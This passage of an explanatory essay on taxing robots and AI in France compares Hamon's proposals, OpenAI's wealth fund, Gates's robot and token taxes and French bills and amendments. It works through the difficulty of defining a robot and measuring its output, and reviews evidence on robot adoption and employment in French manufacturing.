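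The plans differ most in what they would entitle people to. Hamon wanted the state to pay everyone a fixed sum. OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would invest in AI companies and other firms and could pay its returns to citizens, so the amount would depend on financial markets. In its *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, the company also suggested cash, training and wage insurance that would expand automatically when AI disruption passed a set threshold. These measures resemble the Work Transition Fund more than a universal income.

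OpenAI was no clearer than Hamon about the money. The Decoder noted that the paper does not explain how to finance the fund. Altman has suggested that OpenAI and its main rivals each hand over a 5% stake, according to *OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success*, a blog post about a Financial Times report. A 5% stake in a company worth $1 trillion would bring in $2 billion a year at a 4% return, or about $6 for each American. A fund with the same return would need almost €12 trillion, about four times France's annual GDP, to pay every French adult Hamon's €750 a month.

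Hamon, who has left politics, was not surprised by the revival. He credited Altman with looking for serious solutions, but warned in Riché's article that a redistribution fund could lead to a "privatisation of solidarity". In the same article, ethics professor Jean-Christophe Bélisle-Pipon objected that debating the size of the payment distracts from who owns the capital and holds the power. That criticism applies less to Hamon, who wanted the payment to shift power within firms and also promised employees half the voting seats on the boards of large and mid-sized companies.

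The harder problem for France is where the wealth accumulates. Van Parijs told Le Monde that, at best, Americans would share in the gains of American technology companies, because people elsewhere would have no power over those companies. Hamon's charge on value added would not solve this, because French firms could deduct what they paid American AI suppliers.

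## How a robot would be defined and its output measured

A tax office could collect a charge on all value added using only each firm's sales and purchases, without deciding what a robot is. The "social contribution on robots" in Hamon's March programme would also need a rule for which machines count and a way to measure what each one produces or replaces. Hamon supplied neither, and French deputies from the Greens to the far right have since tried to provide them.

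### Three definitions

The best-known European definition dates from 16 February 2017, between Hamon's two versions. The European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) lists five features of a "smart robot". It gains autonomy through sensors or by exchanging data with its surroundings, has at least a minor physical support, adapts its behaviour to its environment, and is not alive. The fifth feature, learning from experience, is optional. Members wanted the definition mainly for liability law, where a physical body matters, to settle who pays when an autonomous machine hurts someone. It suits a tax less well because it leaves out software that processes insurance claims, which has no body, and a factory arm that repeats one fixed movement, which does not adapt.

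The international standard ISO 8373, as summarised by the Conseil d'orientation des retraites, defines an industrial robot as an automatically controlled, reprogrammable machine with several possible uses, programmable in three or more axes, and either fixed or mobile. This definition covers a factory arm but excludes software, as well as a bottling line that can only fill bottles, even if it replaced many people.

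*Proposition de loi relative à l'adaptation du système de cotisations sociales* (D'Intorni, Lelouis and colleagues, 2025) drops the requirement that a robot have a physical body. The bill, no. 1930, covers "material or immaterial" systems, including robots, AI algorithms and software, whose main purpose is to do tasks that employees usually do, without substantial human intervention. A firm owes the contribution only if the system leads directly or mainly to significant job cuts within it. An old bank that closes its counters would therefore owe a contribution that an online bank, which never had counter staff, would avoid.

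Even ordinary industrial robots are hard to count. To identify which French manufacturers bought robots between 2010 and 2015, Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo (2020), in *Competing with Robots*, had to combine information from a trade association, a ministry survey, customs records and tax files. Their online appendix describes the gaps in these sources. Customs, for example, does not record robots from elsewhere in the EU if the buyer's yearly imports of equipment and materials from EU countries total less than €460,000, the price of four or five robots.

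From October 2013 to December 2015, smaller French firms could write off industrial robots faster, so tax offices have already had to decide what counts as one. Firms want their machines to count as robots when that brings a tax break, but a levy would give them the opposite incentive.

### Mady Delvaux's report

The European Parliament's resolution began as a report by Mady Delvaux, a Socialist member from Luxembourg, and her first draft went further on tax. Delvaux (2016), in *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, proposed that firms disclose how many smart robots they used, how much they saved in social contributions by using robots instead of people, and how much of their revenue came from robots and AI. She suggested considering these reports as a basis for taxes and social contributions. The draft contained no tax, but the disclosures would have provided the figures needed to calculate one.

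The legal affairs committee removed the disclosure duty. Its version of 27 January 2017, *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (Delvaux, 2017), instead proposed examining a tax on a robot's work, or a fee for using and maintaining one, to support and retrain people who had lost their jobs. The full Parliament deleted this proposal too, along with a mention of a basic income, and adopted the rest by 396 votes to 123, with 85 abstentions. In March, Hamon gave his Work Transition Fund much the same purpose as the deleted proposal.

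Delvaux complained that her colleagues had "refused to take account of possible negative consequences on the job market", Insurance Journal (2017) reported. The robot industry had argued that robots create jobs by raising productivity, and pointed to German carmakers. The tax passage could not have led directly to a levy in any case, because the Commission could ignore the resolution as long as it gave a reason, according to a European Parliament press release (2017).

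### The imputed wage

The tax could be based on an imputed wage, the pay a person would have earned for doing the machine's task. The Conseil d'orientation des retraites compared this to a tax that France charged until 1965 on imputed rent, the rent homeowners would otherwise have paid. A Spanish trade union, the Unión General de Trabajadores, has proposed charging social contributions to firms that use robots in place of people.

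If a welding robot replaces two welders who each earned €30,000, its imputed wage is €60,000, and at a rounded rate of 40% the firm owes €24,000 a year in contributions. That is almost a quarter of the robot's price of about €100,000. A tax of 3.7% of the price, the top of the range that Costinot and Werning calculated, would be €3,700.

The firm also pays corporation tax on the profit the robot generates, so the state taxes the same machine twice. The council proposes letting the firm deduct the imputed wage from its profit, as it would a real wage, but no longer letting it deduct the robot's depreciation. With corporation tax at 25% and a robot that lasts ten years, the deduction saves the firm €15,000 a year and the lost depreciation costs it €2,500. The state would therefore give back €12,500 in corporation tax, about half of what it collected in contributions.

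The calculation also depends on knowing that the robot does the work of two welders, which is easy in the year the firm installs it. Twenty years later, the firm may be using the third generation of the machine to make a different product, and may never have employed anyone to do that work by hand. An official would then have to invent both the number of workers and their pay.

Bill Gates made the imputed wage famous the day after the Parliament's vote. In *Bill Gates*, an interview for the news site Quartz, Delaney (2017) asked him about taxing the installation of robots. Gates replied that a worker who does $50,000 worth of work in a factory pays income tax and social security tax, and that if a robot does the same thing, "you'd think that we'd tax the robot at a similar level". He wanted the money to fund more carers for the elderly and more teachers for smaller classes, and he was willing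 to slow automation down. His example assumes that one robot replaces one person, but the hardest part of the calculation is working out how many people a robot replaces.

In August 2026 Gates proposed a different tax base. He now wants to tax robots and AI tokens, according to Pringle (2026), in *Bill Gates wants to tax robots to deter businesses from replacing humans*. Tokens are the small units of text in which suppliers measure and sell the use of AI models, and they can be counted without estimating a wage. Bada (2026), in *Bill Gates veut réserver des métiers aux humains et taxer les machines*, described Hamon's plan as a French precedent and noted that Gates also wants to reserve some jobs for people, such as elderly care and primary teaching.

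Gates argues that the tax system favours machines, because an employer pays payroll taxes on a new employee but can usually write off a robot immediately. The point about write-offs is weak, since employers also deduct wages from their profits. Payroll taxes do favour machines, and more so in France than in the United States, except near the minimum wage, where French employers are exempt from most contributions.

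The former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers had called Gates's 2017 proposal "protectionism against progress". Robert Seamans, a professor at New York University, warned that where robots help employees do their work, the tax would lead firms to hire fewer people. Gates, as quoted by Pringle, answers that his critics overlook the value of work to people and society, and that a richer society can afford "a little inefficiency" to keep people employed. He wants to exempt uses that make medicine and education cheaper. Exempting them would require checking what each customer does with its tokens, because a hospital's tokens look the same as a call centre's.

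### The value a machine produces

A levy could instead take a share of the value each machine produces. Benjamin Lucas-Lundy is a deputy from Génération.s, the party Hamon founded after his defeat. He and colleagues from the Green-led group in the Assemblée nationale have tried three times to introduce such a levy.

In February 2023, Lucas, Arrighi and colleagues proposed adding a "robot contribution" to the government's pension reform (*Amendement n° 19486*). Food shops would have paid the pension fund 8.55% of the gross value produced by each self-checkout, up to €103. The deputies chose that ceiling because it was the pension contribution an employer paid for a cashier at the start of her career. A checkout would have reached it after producing about €1,200 of value, so most shops would probably have paid the full €103 per checkout, which is a contribution on an imputed wage. The Assemblée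 rejected the amendment.

In October 2024, *Amendement n° I-2712* to the 2025 budget (Lucas-Lundy, Amirshahi and colleagues, 2024) widened the idea to all robots. The tax would be 1% of the value each robot produced and could not exceed the minimum wage, so as not to discourage investment. Gates, by contrast, wants to slow automation. The amendment left the definition of a robot to the Conseil d'État, which advises the government on the wording of decrees. A year later, *Amendement n° I-2753* (Lucas-Lundy, Amirshahi and colleagues, 2025) returned to self-checkouts, with the same rate and ceiling, as a "first step" towards a general robot tax. The deputies withdrew both budget amendments before any debate. Danielle Simonnet, the deputy who questioned the Oxford forecast in 2026, had signed both.

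None of the three amendments defines "value produced". Suppose customers put €1 million of groceries through a self-checkout in a year. If the value produced is the sales revenue, a 1% tax is €10,000. If it is the shop's value added on those groceries, say €150,000, the tax is €1,500. If it is the €20,000 of cashiers' pay that the shop saves, the tax is €200.

The ceiling is just as unclear, because the two budget amendments tie it to the minimum wage without specifying whether that means the hourly, monthly or annual amount. In October 2025 the minimum wage was €11.88 an hour, about €1,800 a month or €21,600 a year before deductions. If the ceiling were hourly, the tax on each machine would be at most €11.88.

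Better drafting could fix both of those problems, but machines and people would still produce value together. A welding arm and its operator might add €100,000 of value a year. Without the arm, the operator could add €40,000 by hand. Without the operator, the arm would add nothing. If we credit each with the value that would be lost without it, the arm accounts for €60,000 and the operator for €100,000, which adds up to €60,000 more than they produce together. Accountants can calculate the value added of the whole firm because it buys and sells at real prices, but there is no such price between the arm and the operator.

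### Jobs lost in the firm

Bill no. 1930 would base the tax on the number of jobs a firm had cut because of its automated systems. The firm would report this number each year, and an accountant or auditor would certify it. Without adequate data, the base would instead be the share of value added directly attributable to the systems, calculated by a method the government would set by decree. If a precise assessment were impossible, ministers would set flat rates for each sector.

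An auditor can check that a firm has 40 fewer employees than last year but cannot easily determine why. Sales may have fallen, or the firm may have moved the work to a contractor. Managers know the cause best, but they have a reason to blame something other than software. D'Intorni and colleagues partly anticipated this problem by protecting employees who report in good faith that a system is replacing people.

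The fallbacks also give a firm an incentive to keep records too poor for the other measures if it would owe less under its sector's flat rate. Flat rates are the only one of the three measures that the state could apply cheaply, but two firms in the same sector might then pay the same even if one had cut far more jobs.

The bill allocates 60% of the proceeds to the pension fund and unemployment insurance and 40% to lowering employer contributions on human work, so the state would have to collect €1.67 to replace each euro of contributions lost to automation. The 40% moves part of the cost of social protection off wages, as Hamon wanted in January, but on a smaller scale. The bill does not specify how many years a lost job counts for. If it counts only once, the pension fund receives one payment for contributions that it loses every year.

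The bill's sponsors belonged to UDR, the right-wing group led by Éric Ciotti, and to its ally, Marine Le Pen's Rassemblement national. The Assemblée registered the bill on 14 October 2025 and referred it to the social affairs committee. It provided for a national trial from January 2026 and full application from 2028.

D'Intorni, Allegret-Pilot and colleagues (2025), members of the same two groups, proposed almost the same text in *Amendement n° 40* to the 2026 social security budget, but withdrew it before discussion. Their version left out the trial and let the government set the rate by decree. That would have invited a legal challenge, because the French constitution requires Parliament to set the base and rate of taxes. The same objection applies to leaving the definition of a robot to a decree.

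### Four machines

The definitions lead to different results for four machines that French firms might use:

| | European Parliament | ISO 8373 | Bill no. 1930 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welding arm on a fixed path | Probably not, as it does not adapt | Yes | Yes, if the firm cuts jobs |
| Supermarket self-checkout | Probably not, as it barely adapts | No | Unclear, as the customer does the scanning |
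| Bank's chatbot | No, as it has no body | No | Yes, if the bank cuts jobs |
| AI model rented from abroad | No, as it has no body | No | Depends on how closely staff direct it |

The welding arm is the easiest to measure. Other workshops still employ welders, whose pay gives a benchmark for the imputed wage, and the firm knows who did the job before. Only the arm's own value added cannot be measured.

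D'Intorni and colleagues clearly meant to tax self-checkouts, which they said made up more than half of the payment points in urban hypermarkets. But their definition covers only systems that work without substantial human intervention, and at a self-checkout the customer scans every item, doing unpaid the work a cashier was paid to do. Job cuts are hard to see here too, because a supermarket can stop replacing cashiers who leave, or move them to packing online orders.

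The measures would produce very different bills for a bank's chatbot. Suppose it answers a million questions a year and an employee on €30,000 could answer 10,000. Its imputed wage would be the pay of 100 employees, or €3 million, and contributions at 40% would be €1.2 million. But the bank may have cut only 20 jobs, because customers ask a free, instant chatbot many questions they would never have queued to ask a person. Contributions on the lost wages would then be €240,000. The chatbot's value added may be impossible to isolate, because customers do not pay for its answers.

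A rented AI model is the hardest case. Bill no. 1930 at least charges the firm in France for the jobs it cuts, wherever the supplier is, whereas a charge on value added would miss the fee paid to a foreign supplier. But the requirement of no substantial human intervention leaves a large gap. If six employees directing an AI model do the work that ten did before, the firm has cut four jobs but can argue that people still do the work.

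A tax on tokens would avoid these questions. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, proposed one in August 2026. In an interview excerpted on TaxProf Blog, he said it would charge AI companies on the tokens they sell or their AI revenue, whichever is higher, so that they could not lower the bill by redefining a token. The tax would start low and rise if AI caused significant job losses.

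France could collect a similar tax from the French customer, as it does with VAT on business services from abroad. The tax would miss firms that download a model and run it on their own computers. It would also treat a firm that used AI to replace its translators the same as one that used AI to help them.

### Why the exemption for growing firms fails

Hamon's exemption for firms that automated and took on staff sounds fair if each firm's machines affect only its own employees. Acemoglu and colleagues tested that assumption on 55,390 French manufacturers active from 2010 to 2015. Only 598 bought robots in those years, but the buyers included 12 of the 21 firms with more than 5,000 workers and accounted for 20% of manufacturing employment.

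The economists compared robot buyers with other firms in the same narrow industry and area, adjusting for differences in initial size and productivity. Over the five years, hours worked grew about 11% more at the robot buyers, and value added grew about 20% more. Labour's share of value added fell by 4.3 percentage points at the buyers relative to its level at the other firms. When the economists gave larger firms more weight, the relative gain in hours was about 5%.

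They then calculated how far each firm's sales overlapped with those of robot buyers. Where adoption among a firm's competitors was 10 percentage points higher, the firm's employment fell by 2.5%. A robot buyer can lower its costs and prices and take some sales from rivals, who then need fewer people.

Average robot adoption was associated with an estimated 3.2% net fall in industry employment, counting both job gains at firms that bought robots and job losses at firms whose competitors bought them. In an industry with 1,000 jobs, that would mean 7 jobs gained and 39 lost. Under Hamon's exemption, a robot buyer that grew would pay nothing because it had taken on staff, and a shrinking rival without robots would have no robots to tax. The Work Transition Fund would receive no money from either firm, although it would have 32 more people to help.

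Bill no. 1930 has the same gap, because it counts only jobs cut in the firm that uses the system. Contributions on value added would address this better, since they rise with the value added of the firm that buys the robot, whether or not that firm hires.

The estimates do not prove that robots caused all of this. Firms that were going to grow anyway may be more likely to buy robots, and other calculations give an industry loss between 1.2% and 4.1%. The gains at robot buyers are measured relative to similar firms, so in a shrinking industry some buyers will have cut staff and would have owed the levy. The study leaves out jobs that higher productivity in one industry may create in others.

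In Germany, robots reduced manufacturing employment but not total employment, because services grew. In Japan, cheaper robots increased employment in the industries that adopted them, according to research cited in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026). Hamon's exemption would do less harm in an economy like that, but there would also be little reason for the levy, because few jobs would disappear.

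Without the exemption, the levy would have fallen on every firm that automated, including a French factory that used robots to win orders away from a foreign competitor and hired more people in France to fill them.
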